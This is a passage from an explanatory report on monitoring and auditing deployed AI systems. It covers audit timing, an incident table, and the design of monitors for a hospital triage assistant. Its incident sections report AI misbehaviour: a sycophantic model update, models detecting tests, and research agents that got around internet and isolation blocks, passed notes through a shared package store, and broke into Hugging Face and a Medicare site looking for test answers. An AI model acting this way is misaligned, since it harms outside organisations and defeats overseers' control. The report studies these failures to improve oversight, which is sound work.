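The readings in Zou's study were genuine, but their timing was the problem. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied a case in which the readings were unreliable. A principal-agent problem arises when someone relies on another party with different interests, as when a central government relies on cities to report their own pollution.

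China switched its air monitoring to automatic equipment on dates that varied by city. Greenstone and colleagues made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on the day the new monitoring starts, so a sudden change in the figures most likely comes from how people had measured or reported it before.

Reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of particulate matter, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that residents had trusted the old figures and so had protected themselves too little.

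The Chinese figure of 35 per cent is much larger than Zou's 1.6 per cent, but the two numbers measure different things. Automation can change both how often readings arrive and how much control people have over them, so the Chinese result doesn't show the effect of frequency alone.

Automatic monitors don't end manipulation either. Local governments in the United States run many of their own air monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) compared the times when monitors shut down with the times when the same governments issued pollution alerts, to test whether governments skip readings when they expect bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the researchers found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. In China, outside firms now operate monitoring stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* looks at cities that also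 sign related contracts with the firm assigned to them. Pollution figures drop clearly around the time of signing.

For the hospital's assistant, this means that a gap in the monitoring record should itself raise an alert, and that a firm that monitors a host should not sell the host other services.

### How far the pollution studies apply to AI companies

Neither study involved AI companies, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and nobody should expect the 1.6 or 35 per cent figure to hold there. Zou found the largest gap in counties that had a strong reason to look good and could change quickly, which suggests that problems are more likely at AI companies in a similar position.

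AI companies have the means to behave differently when they are being checked. A host can change a model's standing instructions or safety filter within minutes, even for a single customer. If it knows which account belongs to the auditor, it could give that account the full model and everyone else a cheaper, compressed one. Zou compares the pollution gap to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars emitted less pollution during official tests than on the road. NIST's report warns that some models detect when they are being tested, which could cause a similar problem without any decision by the company.

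The motive to prepare for known audit dates is weaker in many cases. A US county that breaks the air limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. An employer in New York City has had much less to fear from a bad bias audit because the city's enforcement has been weak. AI companies will have more reason to prepare as the penalties they face grow.

Zou's study applies best to live tests, where the auditor sends questions to the system on a set day. The hospital's March audit instead samples suggestions from the whole past year, so the host would gain little by behaving well only in March. The weakness of such an audit is that the records may be incomplete or altered, and the Chinese study is more relevant to that problem.

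Both pollution studies also had a way to catch the problem, Zou's through a satellite and the other through the sudden jump in the Chinese figures. Outsiders can do something similar with a hosted model by testing it through ordinary accounts, as Chauvin and colleagues did with their hourly one-letter requests. They can compare how two accounts are treated, but they can't see other customers' private requests, so they can't tell how the hospital's patients are faring.

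### Would random audits do as well?

If the trouble with audits is that companies know when they are coming, a sceptic could argue for unannounced audits instead of continuous monitoring. A company that might be audited on any day has a reason to behave well every day, even if the auditor visits only occasionally.

There is good evidence for part of this. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised trial of roadside alcohol checks in Rajasthan, India, described in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019). According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, the trial covered 183 police stations, 123 of which ran the checks. Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Banerjee and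 colleagues found clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were and adapted.

This trial varied the location of the checks more than the date, but the principle is the same. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the trial, reports that two or three rotating checks a week worked better than one, so the trial does not show that rare checks are enough. The summary also mentions signs that daytime accidents increased, so some of the drinking may have moved to hours with fewer checks.

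Economic theory also supports random checks under some conditions. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, argue that unpredictable bursts of policing can be part of the best strategy, and they find support in Belgian traffic data. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator that inspects a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, the best inspections are random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. If it mainly wants information, regular reviews are better.

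The delay formula shows why the two goals conflict. If audits come at random with an average of one a year, the average wait from any day to the next audit is 12 months, because the time since the last audit doesn't affect when the next one comes. With a fixed yearly date, the average wait is six months. The expected delay for random audits is T/p, so if each audit has an even chance of finding the fault, finding it takes 24 months on average, compared with 18 for fixed yearly audits.

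A compromise is to hold one audit each calendar year on a randomly chosen day. This raises the expected delay to only about 18.5 months. But a company audited in February knows it won't be audited again until at least January.

Theorists also disagree about when surprise inspections motivate best. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, conclude that random inspections are best when the inspected party's work mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic ones when it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Safety work mostly prevents breakdowns, so this favours surprise. However, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that inspections on fixed dates produce the most compliance when the regulator also wants firms to report their own breaches. In their model, the regulator suspends inspections while a firm is reporting a breach. Illinois will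 require AI developers to report critical safety incidents, so this second model may describe those developers better. None of these models covers AI monitoring, and their results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested in that setting.

The best direct test of surprise inspections in organisations is *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. The unannounced inspections were no better at detecting failures to meet the standards. One possible reason is that a hospital can't change much in the weeks before a visit. If so, surprise would add little to audits of an AI company's governance but more to tests of a model that the company can reconfigure overnight. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient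 Safety* points out that the Danish trial did not examine safety culture. Australia now requires short-notice assessments for all its hospitals.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a company saves $10,000 a month by leaving out a safeguard. If random audits take 24 months on average to discover this, the company saves $240,000 first, so the fine has to be larger than that to deter it. If the safeguard prevents a 1-in-100,000 failure and the auditor looks for that failure by sampling 1,000 cases a year, discovery takes about a century and the fine would have to exceed $12 million. In theory, a regulator can always make up for rare detection with a larger fine.

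A trial in Fresno, California, suggests that a regulator can't assume a large penalty will make up for a low chance of detection. *Man vs. Machine*, by Browne, Gazze and colleagues, compared inspectors who looked for illegal garden watering with smart meters that measured every household's use. The trial covered 88,905 households, according to the same researchers' *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection*. Automation raised the share of households punished from 0.1 to 14 per cent and reduced violations by 17 per cent. Higher fines had little effect, though companies may well respond to fines differently from households.

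Fresno's programme also shows a risk of full coverage. Complaints rose by 1,102 per cent, and the city cancelled the programme. According to the Cato Institute's *Man versus Machine*, the city first suspended fines and weakened the rules, then went back to relying on its inspectors.

Random audits are cheaper than continuous monitoring, but possibly by less than the sceptic expects. Zou cites EPA estimates from 1993 that a monitoring site cost about $21,000 a year with readings every sixth day and $41,000 with daily readings, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. He also doubts that random dates would have been practical for those monitors, because each reading took fieldwork and laboratory analysis, and an advance schedule might leak to local polluters. Automated checks of an AI system don't need fieldwork, so once the software exists, an extra check costs little unless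 someone has to review what it flags.

Spending only a little on monitoring may be the worst choice, though. In the theoretical model in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a firm can respond to a penalty by redesigning its violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring gives the regulator more work without reducing total harm.

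Random audits also can't deter a fault that nobody chose. If the hospital starts to receive more elderly patients and the assistant is worse at judging them, neither the host nor the hospital is cheating, and the threat of an audit gives no one a reason to act differently. The problem would affect patients for longer, on average, before someone found it.

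## How long have AI failures gone unnoticed, and what revealed them?

In the cases below, the companies responsible took between three days and about eight weeks to discover the failures. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For the breach of an Australian government website, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

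| Failure | Setting | Began | Found | Made public | What revealed it | Monitoring at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to OpenAI's GPT-4o | Customer use | 24 April 2025 | 27 April (3 days) | 29 April | User feedback and usage data | Yes, but no test for sycophancy |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Customer use | 5 August 2025 | Late August to 4 September (3 to 4 weeks) | By 9 September | User complaints | Regular tests, which missed it |
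| Corrupted text in Claude's answers | Customer use | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September (8 days) | By 17 September | User complaints | Regular tests, which missed it |
| Error in how Claude chose its next word | Customer use | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September (9 to 10 days) | By 9 September | User complaints | Regular tests, which missed it |
| Espionage campaign that used Claude | Customer use | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | 13 November | Anthropic's misuse investigators | Yes |
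| OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal | Internal test | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | Late September | A review of old records | Records existed, but the review came later |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | Internal test | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI (9 days) | 16 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection; a security alert at OpenAI | Security alerts at both companies |

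### Faults that users noticed first

The shortest delay followed an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday, watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

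More frequent checks could have saved a day or two at most. The bigger mistake came before launch, when the automated tests looked good and a small trial group liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI thinks this probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI also used this kind of rating to help judge the trial. A monitor that tracked only the share of thumbs-up ratings might well have recorded the sycophantic model as an improvement, however often it ran.

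Anthropic's faults lasted longer. On 5 August 2025, some requests to its Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but the share rose after a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers, and it peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Two unrelated faults had started a few days earlier. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

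Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. By 9 September, it had acknowledged two of the faults on its status page, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September.

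The company was already testing new versions on benchmarks and trying them on small groups of users first. It says these evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

By a rough calculation, continuous testing would probably have caught the fault when it grew at the end of August, but not in its first three weeks. Suppose Anthropic had put a fresh sample of 1,000 questions through the live service each day, and the model normally got 80 per cent right. The score would vary by about 1.3 percentage points from day to day by chance. When the fault misdirected 0.8 per cent of questions, it would have lowered the score by less than one point, even if all of those questions got wrong answers. At the 16 per cent peak, the fall could have been as large as 13 points, which would be hard to miss.

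A more direct measure, the number of short requests reaching the long-text servers, could have revealed the problem sooner, because it would have risen on 5 August. Anthropic presumably had records of which servers handled each request, since it later calculated the share of misdirected requests for each service that offered the model. But someone would have had to think of counting the misdirected short requests beforehand.

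Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the bad answers. The complaints also conflicted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

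The risk also depended on which company hosted the model. If the hospital's triage assistant had used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic, one or two of its 200 requests a day would have gone to the wrong server in early August. Through Amazon's service, where the share peaked at 0.18 per cent, about one request every three days would have been misrouted at the peak. The hospital would have been unlikely to notice the problem in either case.

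Complaints are much less useful when the customer is the one misusing the system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 that turned out to be a spying operation. The spies had no reason to report it, and their targets might not have known that Claude was involved. Anthropic credits its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse. This supports the case for monitoring, but without a start date for the campaign, it doesn't show how quickly monitoring caught it.

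### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The two cases from 2026 arose in OpenAI's internal tests, where the company had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. They are therefore weaker evidence about the monitoring of deployed products, but they show what can happen when a company monitors its experiments less closely than its products.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models worked as agents that could run programs and take many steps on their own. OpenAI had tried to block the agents from reaching the internet and to isolate agents working on separate tasks from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test.

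The trouble began well before July. In May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents started leaving notes for each other in a software package store they shared. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed signs of this around the same time.

On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the store as a message board during a test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the store offline and revoked the agents' access. Testing resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet the next day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

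The June alert was therefore correct and came two weeks before the breach. OpenAI says the message board's importance was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI also had a monitor that might have helped, but had not applied it to these tests. The monitor examines an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Stopping the test on 27 June could have gained two weeks. Continuous monitoring would have shortened the delay in this case, but acting on the monitoring OpenAI already had would probably have shortened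 it more.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, the company said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's detection software uses a language model to separate important security signals from routine ones, and that the software flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. This is the clearest success for continuous monitoring among these cases, and the monitoring system belonged to the victim.

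Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity inside their own systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The companies, which had each held part of the evidence for several days, then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

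### Eight weeks of unexamined records

Hugging Face's discovery indirectly led OpenAI to find its breaches of Australian government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found them while reviewing past training incidents, after learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October.

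The best-documented of these breaches took place on 18 June. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent got past blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days later. According to Information Age, the team found it through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records must therefore have existed since June, but nobody had examined them closely enough to notice the breach. Reviewing them as they arrived could have removed most of the delay, although the August reviewers had the benefit of knowing from the Hugging Face breach what to look for.

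After learning of the breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Faster detection would not have shortened this wait, which made up about a third of the 84-day total reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

The email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. It arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and staff saw it at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later. A daily check should find a message within 24 hours, so either staff missed it during a check or the checks were more than a day apart. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but the published timeline doesn't indicate that the centre noticed the intrusion before the email.

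### What the companies say they changed

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before launches and that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories, the sequences of steps that an agent takes, before allowing limited use again. A monitor that judges one step at a time may miss a harmful plan if each step looks harmless.

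OpenAI says that before the Hugging Face breach, it monitored the chains of thought in "many" of its main training runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, but it gives no percentages. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For models in its more capable Astra class, it also requires monitoring for all other tool use.

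The companies' claims about these changes are all self-reported, and few of them are measurements.

| Company | Claim | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach | A test on a past incident |
| OpenAI | A second model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested | Preliminary experiments on runs from the same incident |
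| OpenAI | The monitoring system notifies staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light | A goal |
| OpenAI | Staff pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | A rule for staff |
| Anthropic | Quality tests run continuously on the systems that serve customers | A commitment from September 2025 |

The first claim probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked in July. OpenAI says it used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on a known incident should do well on that incident but may do worse on the next one. OpenAI's post also gives no false-alarm rate.

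If staff met both 30-minute limits, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of a serious problem and a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents first accessed Hugging Face's systems three days after getting back onto the internet. The rule also addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Staff must now stop a run unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI says it is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

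Anthropic says it has developed tests that are better at telling a working system from a broken one, and that it will build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. Its post-mortem doesn't say how small a fault the new tests can detect, and it says the company still needs users to report problems.

### Failures missing from the table

These cases are a selected sample, so their average delay would be weak evidence of how long AI failures generally go unnoticed. In most of them, the company that made the mistake also decided what to publish. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

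Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents and reconstructed deleted pages from the public edit history. OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode.

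Fortune (2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff. If the employees are right, people inside the company already knew of the failure, and better monitoring would not have informed the public any sooner.

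Even a detailed disclosure can be incomplete. In its first statement on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Those appeared in the technical report five weeks later. OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded both alerts and the signs in May.

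On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track", which can give those organisations time to fix a weakness before attackers hear of it. Some of the most serious cases may therefore be among the last to be published.

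Other incidents can be dated only roughly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches that dated back to April, and breaches by Google's Gemini models in a May test were confirmed in September. These breaches went unnoticed for at most about four and five months respectively, and possibly for less, because the companies may have known about them before the disclosure and confirmation.

The sample could overstate or understate how long failures go unnoticed. If a monitor catches a fault within ten minutes, the company has little reason to publish a post-mortem, so quick detections are probably missing. The slowest discoveries are missing too, because a fault that began in June 2026 and takes a year to find can't appear in any list until June 2027.

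## What must be built to monitor a deployed system continuously?

Suppose the triage assistant marks a patient as able to wait, and he collapses an hour later. The host had switched to a new version of the model the night before. To connect these two facts and find out whether other patients are at risk, the hospital needs software and staff that can take a case through six steps: record, measure, compare with a limit, alert, investigate and correct.

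When the nurse enters the patient's details, software records them with the assistant's suggestion and the model version. A senior doctor later reviews the case and judges the suggestion unsafe. Her verdict counts towards the failure rate, which is the share of reviewed suggestions that doctors judge unsafe. Software compares that rate with the hospital's limit of 1 per cent. One failure isn't enough to conclude that the rate is above the limit, so the software needs a rule for when to raise an alert.

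If more failures follow and the alert goes off, an engineer sorts them by model version and sees that most came after the switch. The hospital asks the host to restore the old version. Until then, nurses assess chest pain patients without the assistant. The monitor keeps running, and the next few hundred cases show whether the correction worked.

Real investigations can be much harder, because the same bad suggestion can have many causes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, agents' planning and tool use, the servers, and the workflow in which people use the output. If the hospital's form stopped passing on blood pressure readings, the suggestions would get worse even though the model had not changed. The paper reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and finds none that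 covers all the layers of a production system. It also finds that software does most of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating and responding.

The correction may not be simple either, because the hospital can't return to a model that the host has withdrawn. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that fixes to a live system have to come quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. The hospital is left with quicker measures, such as changing the assistant's instructions or restricting what it may be used for.

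### What a usable record holds

An investigator needs enough detail to reconstruct what the assistant received, what it did and what happened next.

| Item | In the triage case | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The nurse's notes, the patient's readings and the hospital's standing instructions | To run the case again |
| Output | The suggestion and any reasons given with it | To see what the nurse saw |
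| Tool actions | A search of the patient's old records, and what it returned | To tell poor judgement from missing information |
| Model version | The model name that the host's server returned | To link failures to an update |
| Settings | The version of the prompt template and the limits on how long and varied answers can be | To check for changes the hospital made itself |
| Time | When the request and the answer were sent | To match the hospital's records with the host's |
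| Outcome | The nurse's decision, the collapse and the doctor's later verdict | To judge whether the suggestion was wrong |

Leaving out one item can make the rest much less useful, as the missing model name did in Facchini's 2025 audit.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose also recording people's decisions, including who approved a change, who waived a requirement and why. They imagine a health system whose doctors use an AI assistant to draft notes after visits. Several months after launch, its safety office notices that some patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up, and that the assistant had drafted many of their notes. To find out whether the assistant contributed to the delays, the office needs to know which version and templates were in use, how often doctors accepted drafts with few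 edits, and who approved expanding use beyond a small trial. Ojewale and colleagues expect a real health system to find these details scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

That case is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that developers leave important measurements out of their logs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed some concern for principles such as fairness and privacy. Even in these projects, developers did not usually log fairness, privacy and explainability metrics. Of 5,733 calls to software libraries built for these purposes, 89.3 per cent concerned privacy and 2.1 per cent fairness.

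The result may not apply to hospitals or large AI companies, whose code is mostly private. The follow-up survey of practitioners received only 22 responses, a response rate of 0.8 per cent. But a fairness auditor who relied on logs from projects like these would probably have to calculate the missing measurements from the raw cases, if the developers had kept those cases.

### Protecting the records against alteration

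After a patient is harmed, the hospital or the host may have reason to change the record. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want audit trails to be tamper-evident, meaning anyone who checks the trail can tell if someone has altered it.

A hash chain is a common way to make later changes to records detectable. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a record, and changing a single letter produces a different hash. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone later changes "can wait" to "urgent" in the collapsed patient's record, its hash will no longer match the copy in the next record.

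Whoever controls the whole store could quickly recompute every later hash to hide the change, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest hash. If the hospital sends it to the auditor every midnight, nobody can alter the previous day's records without creating a mismatch that the auditor can find.

A hash chain can't show that a record was true when it entered the chain, or that every case was recorded. The hospital can check for missing cases by comparing the monitor's total with a separate count. If reception registered 200 patients and the monitor has 197 records, three are missing. The hospital may also have to delete a patient's notes later, which it can do without breaking the chain if it stores the notes separately and puts only their hashes in the chain.

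### When outcomes arrive late or never

To calculate a failure rate, the hospital needs ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome for each case. For the patient who collapsed, the hospital had it within an hour. Another patient might go home with a missed infection and return a week later. If that patient goes to a different hospital instead, the first hospital may never learn of the mistake.

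Late outcomes are a particular problem when the model changes often. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive and the host updates the model every three weeks, the hospital will always be evaluating a version that is no longer in use. The results are still useful, but only if each record includes the model version.

A harder problem is that staff act on the assistant's suggestions, and their actions change the outcomes. Suppose 100 patients have a condition that will make them collapse unless they get prompt treatment. The assistant marks 80 of them as urgent and misses 20. Treatment prevents 60 of the 80 from collapsing. The other 20 collapse, as do the 20 the assistant missed. If monitoring counted only the patients who collapsed, the assistant would appear to catch half of the dangerous cases (20 of 40), when it really catches 80 per cent. The 60 patients whom treatment saved would be counted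 as false alarms.

The hospital could use an outcome that treatment doesn't change, such as a blood test for heart damage taken on arrival. But staff are less likely to order the test for patients the assistant has marked as able to wait, so the missed cases would be the ones most likely to lack a result. It would be better to use blind reviews by senior doctors, as the March audit does, and to hide the outcomes from the reviewers too, although these reviews take up doctors' time.

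It takes less work to use a proxy, a measure that is available immediately and should rise and fall with the failure rate. For example, the hospital might track how often nurses overrule the assistant. But nurses who come to trust the assistant may overrule it less even if it makes as many mistakes as before. The hospital should first check, on past cases, that overruling rose when the failure rate did. Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies as one of six areas where monitoring needs to improve.

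A review by Andersen and colleagues, cited by Naveed and colleagues, examined methods for monitoring the performance of healthcare AI and found little empirical evidence and little practical guidance on how to put such monitoring in place.

### Using one model to grade another

Many organisations would like a language model to review the cases. This grader receives the patient's details, the assistant's suggestion and written criteria, and returns a verdict. It could review all 200 cases a day, while doctors might manage 20.

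To check the grader, the hospital has doctors judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. The simplest comparison, the share of cases on which the grader and the doctors agree, is misleading when failures are rare. If doctors find 10 unsafe suggestions in 1,000, a grader that flags nine of them, along with 10 of the 990 safe ones, agrees with the doctors in 98.9 per cent of cases, slightly less often than a grader that never flags anything, which agrees in 99 per cent.

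The hospital should therefore measure a grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately. In this example, they are 90 per cent and about 1 per cent for the first grader. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that adjusts for chance, also distinguishes the two graders. It is about 0.62 for the first and zero for the second.

Ten failures are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The doctors can find more by reviewing extra cases the grader flagged, but they also need a large random sample of cases it passed, because those include the failures it missed. Two doctors should judge some of the cases independently. If they often disagree, the hospital can't expect the grader to match either of them closely.

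Even a good grader reports the wrong failure rate. If 1 per cent of suggestions are unsafe, this grader will flag 0.9 per cent of all cases correctly and nearly 1 per cent wrongly, for a total of about 1.9 per cent. A hospital that compared this figure directly with its 1 per cent limit would think the assistant was failing. Once it knows the grader's two error characteristics, it can work backwards:

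True failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With 1.89 per cent flagged, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

The correction works only while the grader stays the same. If its false-alarm rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent, it would flag about 2.9 per cent of cases, almost the same share as it would if the assistant's failure rate had doubled. A hosted grader can change overnight, just like the assistant, so doctors have to keep checking it. Vadlamani and colleagues also ask who audits an AI auditor, and they take the question as a reason to treat auditing as a statistical problem in which every measurement has some uncertainty.

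### How a monitor decides that something has changed

The failure rate will move up and down by chance even when the assistant stays the same. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong. If the hospital runs this test every week and the weekly results are independent, it has a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

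The hospital could make each weekly test about 50 times stricter, but it would be slower to notice real faults. It would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run, so adding daily checks during a worrying week would break the guarantee.

A sequential test avoids this because it stays valid however often anyone looks. Suppose the hospital permits a failure rate of 1 per cent and wants to detect a rise to 2 per cent. It starts with a score of 1 and updates the score after each reviewed case:

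- For a failure, it multiplies the score by 2, because a failure is twice as likely at a 2 per cent rate as at a 1 per cent rate (0.02/0.01).
- For a success, it multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, because a success is slightly less likely at the higher rate.

It raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. Two failures in the first 100 cases would produce a score of about 1.5, while six would push it above 20.

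The guarantee holds because the score doesn't change on average when the true rate is 1 per cent. Each new case multiplies it by an average of 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. The score starts at 1, so its average stays at 1, even if we stop updating it once it reaches 20. Since the score is never negative, reaching 20 more than one time in 20 would push that average above 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, over any number of cases.

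When the true rate is 2 per cent, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.0039, per case. It must reach ln 20, or about 3, to trigger the alarm, which takes roughly 765 cases on average. The true average is a little higher because the last failure usually carries the score past 20. Doctors reviewing 20 cases a day would need more than five weeks, and one doctor reviewing a single case a day would need over two years.

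The same calculation shows how the test performs at other failure rates.

| True failure rate | Average number of reviewed cases before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | At least a 95% chance that the alarm never sounds |
| 1.5% | About 7,500 |
| 2% | About 765 |
| 5% | About 120 |

The test catches serious faults quickly but slight ones very slowly. If the true rate is 1.4 per cent, which is above the hospital's limit, the score tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. To detect such small increases, the hospital has to design the test around a target below 2 per cent, which will require many more cases.

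A grader can speed up detection despite its errors. It flags 1.9 per cent of cases when failures are at the permitted rate and would flag 2.8 per cent if failures doubled, so the hospital would set the test to distinguish those two rates. The alarm would then take about 1,600 cases, twice as many as with doctors, but the grader reviews 200 cases a day, so the wait would be about eight days instead of 38.

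After a long period of good performance, the basic test takes longer to detect a new fault. After 2,000 cases at the permitted rate, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.002, and detection would take about 2,400 cases instead of 765. The hospital can restart the test at 1 whenever the host announces an update, though each restart adds a chance of a false alarm of up to 5 per cent. For unannounced changes, it can keep the score from ever falling below 1. Factories have used a version of this method, known as CUSUM, for decades. With this method the lifetime guarantee no longer holds, and in this example there would be a false alarm about once every 7,000 cases, or roughly once a year at 20 cases a day.

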